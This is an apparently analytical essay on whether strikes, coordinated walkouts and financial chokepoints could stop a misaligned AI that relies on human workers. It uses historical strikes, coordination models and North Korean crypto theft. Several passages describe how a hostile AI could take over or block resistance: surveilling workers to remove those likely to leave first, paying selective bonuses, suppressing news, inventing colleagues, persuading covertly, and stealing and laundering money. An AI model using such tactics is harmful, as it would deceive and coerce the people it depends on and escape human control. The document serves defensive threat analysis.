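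The German government printed money to cover the costs of idle mines and factories while its tax income was collapsing. This turned the severe inflation of 1922 into one of the worst hyperinflations in history. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks in January 1923 and 4.2 trillion in November. The new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance on September 26, after eight and a half months.

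The stoppage was never complete. The British journalist Morgan Philips Price reported that only four of the region's 89 blast furnaces were working, in a dispatch reprinted as GHDI's *Morgan Philips Price on the End of Passive Resistance in the Ruhr*. But Rosenberg (1936) writes in *A History of the German Republic* that the mine owners kept their pits open and coal production never stopped. The government had offered the owners compensation, but they did not want to bear the losses from closing. They argued that people in the Ruhr needed the coal themselves, which was partly true.

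France gained little from occupying the Ruhr. The occupation strained its finances, and when it asked Britain and the United States for help, they pushed it into a settlement. Its troops left in 1925, and Germany got easier terms for its debt. The strikers had given up long before then, so they were defeated even though their country had partial success. The case suggests that a strike can ruin an occupier's plans even when the strikers run out of money first, provided the occupier needs the support of allies and creditors.

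### The Dutch railway strike

The Dutch railway workers of 1944 had better funding and more unity than the resisters in the Ruhr, but their strike still did not stop the trains the Germans most needed. On September 17, as Allied paratroopers landed around Arnhem, the Dutch government in exile in London called on them to strike to keep German reinforcements from moving by rail. About 30,000 stopped work, and many went into hiding. An underground bank run by the financier Walraven van Hall paid them, and the government in exile guaranteed its loans.

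Germany brought in several thousand of its own railway workers, enough to run its military trains. It did not run most of the trains that carried food and coal to Dutch civilians. In retaliation for the strike, it also banned food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. By the time food could move again, fuel was short, and then the canals froze. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. Historians disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the strike, because the embargo, the frost and the fighting would have caused hunger even without it.

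The strikers had expected the Allies to arrive within days or weeks, but the attack at Arnhem failed, and the strike lasted until Germany surrendered in May 1945.

The same railway had carried more than 100,000 Jews toward the German border between 1942 and early September 1944 without a strike. Its staff refused to work when a government they trusted told them all to stop on the same day, and by then they also expected Germany to lose.

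### Myanmar since 2021

Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021. Doctors and nurses began walking out within two days, and teachers, bank clerks, railway workers and civil servants joined them. At the peak, hundreds of thousands of public employees had stopped working. Most banks closed for weeks, and trains stopped running. In Sharp's terms, the army had lost authority, people and skills all at once. Kapp had fallen in less than a week after losing much the same things.

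The army survived the walkouts because it still had money and most of its soldiers stayed. Foreign companies paid it more than a billion dollars a year for natural gas, which a small workforce can pump offshore and send abroad through pipelines. It also owned large businesses. Its soldiers lived with their families in military compounds, away from the people they were shooting. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted, but no major unit changed sides.

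The army then punished the strikers. By May 2021 it had suspended more than 125,000 teachers, and it evicted railway workers from state housing. Donations supported some strikers but were far too small to replace years of lost wages, and many strikers went back to work. Striking doctors treated patients in private and charity clinics, but public hospitals were badly short of staff when a deadly wave of Covid-19 arrived that summer. Much of the resistance turned into a civil war. Nearly five years after the coup, the army was still in power and held an election without the main opposition party.

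Myanmar may be the most troubling of these cases for the AI question. The army could let schools, hospitals and railways collapse because its soldiers stayed loyal and it had a source of income that needed few workers. An AI that had automated most of its supply chain would be in a similar position.

### Comparing hundreds of campaigns

A few famous cases cannot show how often refusal works. Vigorous public resistance to coups is rare compared with acquiescence, according to an entry in the Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010). The best-known attempt to count is *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each involving at least 1,000 people, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success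 if it achieved its main goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result.

By that standard, 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan thought the main reason was size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one, because students, grandparents and civil servants can join a strike more easily than a guerrilla army. Larger and more varied crowds are also more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers, and nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to win when security forces defected. Nonviolence had a large advantage against governments at home but only a slight one in struggles over territory, including those against foreign occupiers. An AI would have more in common with an occupier than with a government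 at home.

Critics have argued that the data may leave out many failed peaceful movements. Police can crush such a movement before it reaches 1,000 people, and it may leave no record, while a failed armed revolt usually makes the news. If many of these failures are missing, the 53 percent success rate is too high. Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledged this problem and tried to reduce it by asking experts on each region to check their list. Movements may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak, which could make those methods look more effective than they are. Other researchers, including Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, have objected that many of the "nonviolent" campaigns included riots, stone-throwing or arson, so their success can't be credited to peaceful methods alone.

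The success rate has since fallen. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns won about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time since 2010. Violent campaigns since 2010 did even worse, at 8 percent. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the rate for protest movements seeking to change a whole political system appeared to have halved again in the early 2020s, to about one in six. That figure is based on only a few years, and some campaigns have won since. In Bangladesh, for example, the prime minister fled in August 2024 after the army declined to enforce a curfew against protesters.

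Chenoweth suggested several reasons for the decline. Recent campaigns are smaller, drawing an average of 1.3 percent of the population at their peak, compared with 2.7 percent in the 1990s. They rely more on marches and less on strikes. Governments have also learned to use digital surveillance and to split movements from within, and an AI could probably do both better than any government.

Activists often quote another of Chenoweth's findings, that campaigns almost never failed once 3.5 percent of the population had taken part at the same time. Chenoweth later named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. Even as a rule of thumb, the figure is of little use for predicting resistance to a hostile AI. It comes from campaigns against governments that needed most of their population to keep working, and crowds of that size usually had the sympathy of many more people who stayed at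 home. An AI at Cotra's milestone of 1,000 workers would not need most people to work.

### What would change against an AI

An AI that still depended on people would meet Sharp's condition. If it needed tens of millions of them, as Cotra thinks today's systems do, a widespread refusal to work could hurt it as badly as the civil servants hurt Kapp. But a general strike might be a poor way to hurt it. The plotters needed little that week from the metalworkers of Seoul or the strikers of mainland France, but a great deal from the air controller and the pilots. An AI would have a similar need for people such as grid operators and the engineers who repair chipmaking machines. It would be weaker still if it faced an equivalent of the Reichsbank, an institution outside its control that could refuse its payments.

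An AI could also prepare for a strike in ways that Kapp did not. Germany found several thousand replacement railway workers in 1944 because it had its own national railway. An AI could train replacements in advance, guide them through earpieces, or store the spare parts it would need to keep operating during a walkout.

Owners and workers might unite more easily against an AI than they did in the Ruhr, where the mine owners expected to stay in business whoever won. An employer who thought the AI would kill him would have less reason to keep his business running. Many owners would still hesitate to shut down if their firm might fail next month and the danger seemed years away.

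Strike pay looks like the easiest problem to solve. Paying ten million people $20,000 each to stay away from work for a year would cost governments $200 billion, roughly a fifth of annual US military spending. Germany in 1923 could not raise enough through taxes or loans to pay its strikers, but a group of rich countries could. But they could not buy food that nobody was growing or delivering, so the money would help only if the strike spared the work that keeps everyone else alive. Writing about technology, Martin similarly argues that communities able to feed and shelter themselves can hold out longer.

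The most important advantage strikers would lose against a hostile AI is the chance that security forces will defect. Soldiers who refused to attack decided the outcome in Moscow and gave lawmakers time in Seoul. Protesters won them over because the soldiers had consciences, families in the same city and a future to worry about. A robot running a hostile AI's software has none of these, and killing a peaceful crowd would not make it doubt its side. Sharp expected a ruler's brutality to drive away supporters in this way, which he called "political jiu-jitsu". Brutality could still turn human helpers against an AI, and other AI systems might refuse to take part, as some agents at OpenAI refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. An AI that relied on human guards would have the same weakness as the Moscow plotters until it had enough robots to replace those guards.

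Most rulers also want the population to stay alive. Kapp wanted to govern Germany, and France wanted coal from the Ruhr. Even the German occupiers of the Netherlands eventually let some food through. An AI that did not value people for their own sake would need to keep alive only its workers and the farmers and drivers who supplied them, and only for as long as it needed their work. It could also threaten to starve strikers' relatives.

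Sharp thought non-cooperation most often succeeded through accommodation, in which the opponent agrees to concessions, and Chenoweth and Stephan measured success by whether a campaign got what it asked for. Against an AI, a negotiated victory could be worth very little. If the AI needed its workers for another six months, it could agree to outside inspections, higher pay and a share in decisions, persuade everyone to go back to work, and use the time to finish the robots that would replace them. Strikers who wanted more than a delay would have to make the AI give up its servers and factories before they went back.

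## Why people who want to stop may keep working

Everyone in a control room may want to stop working for a hostile AI and still come in the next morning, because each person is waiting for others to leave first. From the outside, they look the same as workers who are content.

### Hidden opposition

Preference falsification means publicly showing support one does not privately feel, because of social or political pressure. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. His paper *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) recounts that a CIA study in September 1977 found the shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was telling close associates that the shah would probably survive it.

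In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the reward or punishment for being seen on that side against the discomfort of pretending. The reward or punishment depends on how many others are on that side. While almost everyone seems loyal, open dissent is lonely and dangerous, so dissenters pretend to be loyal, which makes loyalty look more common than it is.

People can hide their opposition to a government for decades and then bring it down within weeks. In one of Kuran's examples, support for the opposition falls to nothing if people expect less than 20 percent of the population to join it, and grows to include everyone if they expect more. A minor event that raised expectations from 19 to 21 percent would bring the government down, though hardly anyone's private opinion had changed. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern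 Europe, argues that people there had given governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" by hiding their feelings.

Kuran's model gives less reason to expect that exposure alone would make people stop working. In another of his examples, a fifth of the population privately sides completely with the opposition but still supports the government in public because nobody else has publicly opposed it. Proof of an AI's hostility could likewise turn a whole workforce against it while everyone keeps working. To stop, the workers would also need a reason to expect each other to stop.

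Kuran's theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe private opinions directly and people may exaggerate their earlier opposition once a regime has fallen. The theory implies that an AI might not know how close its workers were to leaving.

### One worker's threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed how a small difference between two groups can decide whether everyone acts or almost nobody does. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter mostly used riots as his example, but he also listed strikes as an application. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, because they have more to lose by being among the first.

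Suppose a hostile AI controls a plant with 100 workers, and each worker will leave once a certain number of others have left. This threshold is 0 for one worker, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The worker with threshold 0 walks out first. The worker with threshold 1 then follows, which makes two, so the worker with threshold 2 leaves as well. This continues until all 100 have left.

If the worker with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first worker would still walk out, but no one would follow. The other 99 would keep working because each of them needs to see at least two people leave first.

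The two workforces are almost equally hostile to the AI, and an opinion poll would not tell them apart. Yet a manager would probably report a mutiny at one plant and a single troublemaker at the other. A workforce that stays on the job may therefore dislike its employer as much as one that walks out.

Real groups are unlikely to have such neatly spaced thresholds, but the problem can arise without them. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (a measure of their spread) is 12, about four of the 100 workers leave and the walkout stops. If it is 13, everyone leaves. The average worker is equally cautious in both cases, but the second group has a few more people willing to leave early.

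The model assumes that workers can see how many others have left and that they don't make joint decisions. The 40 data-center technicians would each leave only if at least 25 others did, so none of them would go first. To start a walkout, they would need to agree on a time and leave together.

### Acting on uncertain news

Even a joint walkout requires people to guess what others will do. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, analyze such guesses. In a global game, each person has slightly different and slightly inaccurate information about the same facts, and must decide whether to take a risk that is more worthwhile if others take it too. Their example is about investment, but it applies equally well to a strike.

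Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, maintain a machine that a hostile AI needs. Let *v* be what each of them gains if both walk out. Walking out alone is worse by 1, because the one who leaves loses the job and the machine keeps running. Ana's payoffs are:

| | Ben walks out | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana walks out** | *v* | *v* − 1 |
| **Ana stays** | 0 | 0 |

If *v* is above 1, Ana should leave whatever Ben does. If it is below 0, she should stay. If it is between 0 and 1, she should do what Ben does, so they might both leave or both stay.

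In practice neither of them knows *v* exactly. Each has an estimate with a small random error, and this settles which outcome they reach. Ben will certainly stay if his estimate is below 0. If Ana's estimate is barely above 0, there is almost an even chance that Ben's is below 0, so she would expect to lose by leaving and she stays too. Ben can work this out, which gives him a reason to stay at a slightly higher estimate, and so on upward. Similar reasoning works downward from 1, where leaving is the safe choice. The two lines of reasoning meet at one half. There, Ana thinks Ben is as likely to leave as to stay, so her expected gain from leaving is *v* − ½, which is zero.

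If *v* is really 0.4, both engineers would be better off if both left, and both probably know this, but they stay. More accurate estimates do not help, because the cutoff remains at one half however small the errors are. Morris and Shin show that the cutoff is also one half for a large group in which the payoff from leaving rises steadily with the share of people who leave.

Public news can change this. Suppose Ana learns that the AI is weaker than she thought, either from a private message or from an equally reliable broadcast that she knows Ben also heard. Either report should raise her estimate of *v* by the same amount, but the broadcast also raises her estimate of Ben's estimate, which gives her another reason to leave.

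Morris and Shin call the ratio between the two effects the publicity multiplier. For someone who is exactly undecided, and for public and private news with the same typical error *s*, their formula simplifies to:

multiplier = (1 + *a*) / (1 − *a*), where *a* is about 0.33/*s*

Public news counts about twice as much as private news when *s* is 1, equal to what a person loses by leaving alone, and almost five times as much when *s* is one half. When *s* falls below about a third, the model no longer always gives a single answer, and a full walkout and no walkout can both be possible again.

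A union official who reads a newspaper report aloud to workers can achieve more than the newspaper did, because each worker knows that the others heard it too. But news that hurts the strike has the same added effect. If a trusted minister says on television that the reports about the AI are false, each worker knows that the others also heard the denial.

### Leipzig in 1989

About 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt in June 1953, and the government suppressed it violently. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of in the country for 36 years, according to Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*

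In the 1980s a small congregation met on Mondays at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. On September 4, 1989, around 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The crowd grew to about 10,000 by early October and roughly 70,000 on October 9, when many marchers feared the police would shoot. No group had organized that night's gathering and there was no crackdown, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern. On November 6 more than 300,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later.

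The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five waves between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) interprets them as a process in which each crowd revealed some of what people had been hiding about the regime. Someone who stayed home one week could see how many had marched and reconsider before the next. In Lohmann's account, a crowd has the most effect when it is larger than people expected, and moderate marchers matter more than known extremists. At a captured power company, a cautious supervisor's resignation might persuade more people than a habitual complainer's.

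The Leipzig protests support Kuran's account of hidden opposition that breaks out suddenly. The crowd grew about 250-fold in nine weeks, which would be fast enough to matter against an AI that needed people for years. Because the protests had a fixed time and place, people could join without contacting an organizer, whose messages the secret police might have read.

But these marches took place in the evening, and most East Germans still went to work the next day. The marches show that people can overcome their fear of being seen to disagree, but are weaker evidence about whether people would give up their wages. The marchers also had reason to think that the Soviet Union, which had sent tanks in 1953, would not do so again.

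### Telling people about each other

In one field experiment, people who learned that more of their classmates planned to protest became less likely to go themselves.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied 1,234 students at a Hong Kong university around the time of the annual pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought planned to. About 17 percent of students planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

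| What students had guessed | Effect on expected turnout of other students | Effect on own turnout | Own turnout without the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | up 4.5 points | down 2.1 points | 3.5 percent |
| Above 17 percent | down 9.5 points | up 6.4 points | 0.9 percent |

In both groups, students were more likely to march if they expected fewer others to. Granovetter's model assumes the opposite. Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. Students may have stayed away once they thought the march would be big enough without them. They also believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may have marched to show friends how committed they were, since joining a small march shows more commitment than joining a large one.

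The result depends on very few people, since only 37 of the 1,234 students said they had marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who were told the true figure marched, compared with one of the 113 who were not told. The drop in turnout among those who had guessed too low was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, though the combined result for both groups was much stronger.

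Cantoni and colleagues do not claim that all protests work this way. The Hong Kong march was part of a long-running movement in a city that still protected many freedoms, so a student who missed it could go the following year. They think people may be more likely to join a large crowd when a single confrontation will either remove a dictator or end the movement. A strike against a hostile AI would probably be more like that kind of confrontation. But if a walkout already seemed certain to succeed, some workers might reason like the Hong Kong students and keep working for their wages while others stopped the AI.

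The other experiment, in *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), was about what people consider acceptable. The participants were 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men answered in groups of 30 from the same area, and the average man knew about half of his group. Still, about three-quarters of them underestimated how many of the others in their group agreed.

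The researchers told half of the men the true figure for their group. Then they offered every man a choice between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who had not heard the figure, 23 percent chose the service. Hearing the figure raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

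Three to five months later, the wives of men who had heard the figure were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16 percent, compared with 6 percent of the other wives) and to have had an interview (6 percent, compared with 1 percent). The study was too small to show whether more of them found work.

In a separate trial with about 300 Saudi women looking for temporary work, a survey company told some of them that 82 percent of young married men approved of women working outside the home. Among women who weren't told this, 18 percent chose a better-paid job outside the home over a similar one at home. The share was 15 points higher among those who were told. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but found different patterns on questions about how that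 work affects families.

The two experiments suggest that it could be safer for organizers to announce "Nine in ten of your coworkers think it is wrong to work here" than "Nine in ten of your coworkers are leaving tomorrow." The Saudi men found it less embarrassing to act on their opinion once they learned that others shared it, whereas the Hong Kong students learned how many others planned to act, which may have made their own effort seem less necessary. Organizers could also collect secret promises to leave that take effect only if enough people sign. Nobody would then risk leaving alone, and a worker who refused to sign might cause the walkout to fail.

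The Saudi result is a weak guide to how much such an announcement would achieve. A worker who defied a hostile AI might risk much more than the gossip and lost gift card that a husband risked by signing his wife up. The husband could also act without waiting for anyone else, whereas a worker who strikes alone achieves very little.

### What an AI could change

An AI could try to keep its workers from finding out how many of them want to leave. It might begin by monitoring their messages to identify those who would walk out first. In Granovetter's first group of 100, transferring the worker with threshold 0 to another site would prevent the whole walkout. If the AI could recognize such people, it could prevent a strike without punishing or even frightening anyone else.

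The AI might have difficulty identifying the people willing to quit early. Nobody knows exactly how many others would have to quit before they did, and people who know they are being watched are careful about what they write. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 full-time employees and many more informers, and still could not prevent the Leipzig demonstrations. An AI could read and compare far more conversations than the Stasi did. But if many people in a group were willing to quit early, removing a few of them would not help the AI much.

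Selective rewards could work without such precise knowledge. Two of Kuran's examples differ only in how well each side rewards its supporters. In one, the opposition takes off once people expect more than 50 percent of the population to join it, while in the other the threshold is 20 percent. An AI could raise that tipping point by paying a bonus to everyone who reported for work during a scare. It might save money by secretly offering more to the few who seemed most likely to quit first. A sudden public bonus could backfire, though, because all the workers would learn at once that their employer was worried about losing them.

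An AI that controlled a company's communications could also keep bad news private. It could delete a report from the staff message board, give each worker a different explanation, and invent colleagues who said they were staying. Workers might still learn that the AI was hostile, but they would not know who else had learned it, so the news would lose the extra influence that Morris and Shin attribute to public news. This would be hard to do to a crew that eats lunch together, but much easier with people who had never met and took instructions through earpieces, as in Cotra's scenario of an AI that needs only a thousand helpers.

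How much an AI could achieve by persuasion seems to depend on whether it argues openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can get people to give something up, not only change an answer on a survey.

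In an experiment with 3,160 people, covert persuasion by a chatbot changed opinions much less than open persuasion did (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to change their minds. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

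These results are unfavorable to a misaligned AI because it would have to persuade people covertly before it was exposed, and covert persuasion seems to work badly. After exposure it could argue openly, but neither study tested whether people would find an AI convincing once they knew it was an enemy, and some might refuse to listen. Honest AI systems could meanwhile argue openly that the misaligned AI's workers should leave.

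However, an AI could keep workers who disliked it just by convincing them that their colleagues were going to stay. That may be easier than changing a political opinion, since people often have little evidence about what their colleagues privately think. In Riyadh, a single true statistic changed what men believed about their neighbors and what some of them did, and a believable false one might have the same effect.

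### A threat to everyone

Optimists can reply that people would unite more easily against a hostile AI than against a dictator. A dictator has real supporters, such as officials who owe him their careers, so a dissenter has to wonder which neighbors sincerely support him. Almost nobody would want an AI to kill them, so workers who knew that it meant to could be fairly sure that their colleagues hated it too.

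A small increase in boldness could make a large difference in Granovetter's model. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, only about four workers in 100 leave. If the danger made everyone slightly bolder and lowered the average to 20, all 100 would leave. Optimists therefore do not have to assume that a common threat makes ordinary people much braver.

But the threat might not make people bolder, because they would still face the same free-rider problem as the technician with the $50,000 job. In Kuran's model, people ignore how good or bad a government is for them when they choose a side, because one person's choice hardly affects who governs. If workers thought the same way, a threat to everyone's life would make them hate the AI more without giving any of them a selfish reason to leave first. They might also be more afraid of the AI than of a dictator, which would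 raise their thresholds.

Evidently, not everyone acts only out of self-interest. In Czechoslovakia in 1989, crowds demonstrated after working hours, when organizers could not check who had come and neighbors could not find and punish those who had stayed home. *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (Saxonberg, 1999) uses this to argue against theories that explain protest by private rewards and penalties. In Hong Kong, Cantoni and colleagues found that more altruistic students were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views.

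Protesters may also overestimate their influence. Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objected that these people already knew the protests had succeeded, which could have changed how they remembered their earlier beliefs. Opp replied that the surveys did show protesters overestimating their chances. If he is right, workers might join a strike that they would leave to others if they calculated carefully.

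Lohmann also showed that selfish people who judge their influence correctly may still take part if the group is small. In one example, a regime falls if at least three of ten people revolt. Each person privately knows how much they would lose by joining, which is somewhere between nothing and the full benefit of success. They join if this loss is smaller than the benefit multiplied by the chance that their own participation decides the outcome.

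This example has three possible results. In one, each person has about a 28 percent chance of joining, and the regime falls about 57 percent of the time. In another, each has about a 4 percent chance, and the regime almost never falls. In the third, nobody joins because nobody expects anyone else to. Lohmann acknowledged that such models have trouble explaining crowds of thousands, because one more person hardly ever changes the result at that size.

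The free-rider problem should therefore be less severe for a few specialists than for millions of ordinary workers. If ten engineers maintain a machine that an AI cannot replace, and the machine stops when three of them leave, each engineer has a real chance of affecting whether it stops. They could also meet and agree to leave together. An AI would have good reason to keep them apart, because as long as each expected the others to stay, all ten might keep working.

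## Cutting off the money that pays workers

Governments could try to end paid labor for a misaligned AI by blocking workers' wages, without persuading anyone to strike. Ten engineers who each expect the others to stay might all leave if their wages stopped. Governments would have to act through financial chokepoints, which are the banks, exchanges, token issuers and payment networks that can block payments many people depend on.

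### Four steps from money to wages

To pay a worker, an AI has to get money, keep it somewhere, turn it into something the worker can spend, and send it. Different organizations can interfere at each step:

| Step | Who can block it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Getting funds | Banks and exchanges that notice a theft, and employers who check whom they are paying | Ordinary-looking income raises no alarm |
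| Holding them | Banks, and companies that issue digital tokens | Some digital money has no issuer |
| Converting them | Exchanges and banks that check customers' identities | Some brokers don't check, and some people lend their names |
| Paying a worker | Banks, card networks and hiring websites | Cash and goods bypass them |

Sanctions authorities can act at every step. When the US Treasury sanctions someone, American banks must freeze that person's accounts, and foreign banks that need dollars usually cut the person off too. But sanctions law was written for people and organizations. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction parts of Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, because nobody owned those parts or could change them. A government could still sanction the people and firms an AI used, once it had identified them.

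In the transcript of their interview, Patel asks Shulman how an AI would set up all these employment contracts, since opening a bank account takes a physical person and the financial system is full of delays and rules. Shulman answers that he was thinking of quieter uses of stolen money. He says an AI could contact people electronically, including criminals, and hire them under false pretenses.

### What North Korea managed to keep

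North Korea has tested these defenses more than anyone else. In February 2025 its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed North Korea, listed about 50 of the addresses involved and asked private companies to block the money, but Bybit's chief executive said in April that less than 4 percent of it had been frozen. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 governments, North Korea had turned all of the money into ordinary currency by September, though "all" presumably excludes the frozen part.

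That is roughly $200 million a month, before losses and brokers' fees. At $50,000 a year each, it would pay about 48,000 people.

Governments and companies did much better after the theft from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on October 29, 2026. Hackers took $6.36 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. Some of it was in stablecoins, tokens that the issuing company promises to exchange for dollars and can freeze in anyone's digital wallet. Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether's total soon reached nearly $1.57 billion, and the crypto firm Ripple froze about $200 million, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). By November 23 the United States had helped to freeze, seize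 or return more than $2.9 billion, about 46 percent of the stolen money, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

What the hackers stole probably explains much of the difference between 4 and 46 percent. The Bybit money was almost all ether, which, like bitcoin, has no issuer that can freeze it. The day after the Binance theft, the attackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

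Even the better result left more than half the money unrecovered, and the thefts keep growing. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024. The American government put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). TRM Labs counts $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. Yeon-woo Lee writes in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) that the Binance theft alone equals 22 percent of North Korea's 2025 economic output.

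These cases favor the optimists in two ways. First, an issuer can freeze stolen tokens without knowing who stole them, since it only has to see which wallets received them, so attribution matters less here than it does for a strike. Second, North Korea has had help that a hostile AI might not get. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks, along with brokers and other helpers in several countries. China may tolerate some of this because it does not want its neighbor to collapse, but it would have no such reason to be lenient with an AI that threatened Beijing. The brokers would also have to reconsider, because they could not spend their fees if the AI killed them.

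An AI might not need foreign banks, though, if a government had accepted one of Shulman's bargains and let it use its own.

### Remote jobs under false names

North Korea also earns money by sending computer specialists abroad, where they take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and pass most of their wages to the state. In 2024 a UN panel reported an estimate that these specialists bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. A UN resolution required every country to send North Korean workers home by December 2019, but the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team later found groups of these specialists in at least eight countries, including 1,000 to 1,500 workers in China.

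North Koreans seeking jobs at American companies depend on people who lend them a name and an address. One was Christina Chapman of Arizona, who helped them get jobs at more than 300 companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million, an average of about $55,000 per company, which looks like an ordinary salary. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

An AI that could do remote work could earn money in much the same way. This would be harder to stop than theft because no robbed exchange would raise the alarm, and the employer may be happy with the work. The 11 governments advise companies to check remote workers' documents and bank details, avoid paying them in cryptocurrency, and question requests to pay into an account in another name. These checks would catch a careless AI but would be less useful against one helped by someone like Christina Chapman,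 a real person with a real address.

### The Islamic State on half pay

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, paid tens of thousands of fighters while under UN sanctions. In December 2015 Adam Szubin, then the US Treasury's senior sanctions official, estimated that it had looted between $500 million and $1 billion from bank vaults and made more than $500 million from oil. It also taxed the people it ruled. Iraq cut off bank branches in the group's territory, but much of this money was cash that did not have to cross a border.

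Islamic State's cash was easier to reach with air strikes than with sanctions. In January 2016 American aircraft destroyed a building in Mosul where the group stored banknotes. Around that time its leaders in Raqqa, Syria, told fighters that "exceptional circumstances" required halving everyone's pay, but that they would keep handing out food twice a month. American officers reported more desertions that spring. Even so, the group held Mosul until July 2017, when Iraqi forces took it after a nine-month battle.

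Many of the fighters believed in the cause, and deserters risked execution. People who worked for an AI only for the wages might leave sooner if it halved their pay. But the case suggests that reducing an employer's funds may not work quickly if the employer controls territory.

### The size of the payroll

Ten thousand people at $50,000 a year cost $500 million. Ten million people at $20,000 cost $200 billion. North Korea's thefts would cover the smaller payroll easily and the larger one not at all:

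| Source of money | People it could pay for a year at $50,000 | At $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts in 2024 ($1.19 billion) | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Thefts in 2025 (about $2 billion) | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Thefts in 2026, to October 30 ($7.4 billion) | 148,000 | 370,000 |
| Binance theft, less what was recovered or frozen ($3.5 billion) | 70,000 | 175,000 |

The $200 billion payroll is 27 times what North Korea stole in the first ten months of 2026. It is also more than the $162.8 billion that Binance was holding for all its customers, according to the 2025 annual report that Reuters cites. A thief who took all of Binance's holdings could not sell them at that price. Bitcoin fell by more than 3 percent on the news of a much smaller theft.

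These figures support Shulman's remark that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not be enough to build a nation-scale military. Thirty billion dollars would pay 1.5 million people $20,000 each for a year, with nothing left for weapons, chips or electricity. An AI that needed ten million workers would have to run a large part of the real economy, or control someone who did.

However, an AI at Cotra's milestone of 1,000 helpers would need only $50 million a year to pay them $50,000 each. Paying them $1 million each would take less than North Korea stole in 2024. If the AI stole as much as North Korea did and a freeze recovered half of it, the rest would still easily cover $50,000 each. Blocking stolen money therefore offers the least protection when the AI needs the fewest people, which is also when a strike is least likely to work.

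### Payments by AI agents

In 2025 companies began building payment systems for AI agents, and these differ in how well they identify a responsible person. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, attaches a digitally signed record of what the user authorized. Visa and Mastercard introduced systems in which an agent pays through a customer's card, so the bank that issued the card knows who the customer is. x402, from the exchange Coinbase, lets software pay a website in stablecoins without opening an account there, so the seller may see only a wallet address. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze that wallet but may not know who owns it either.

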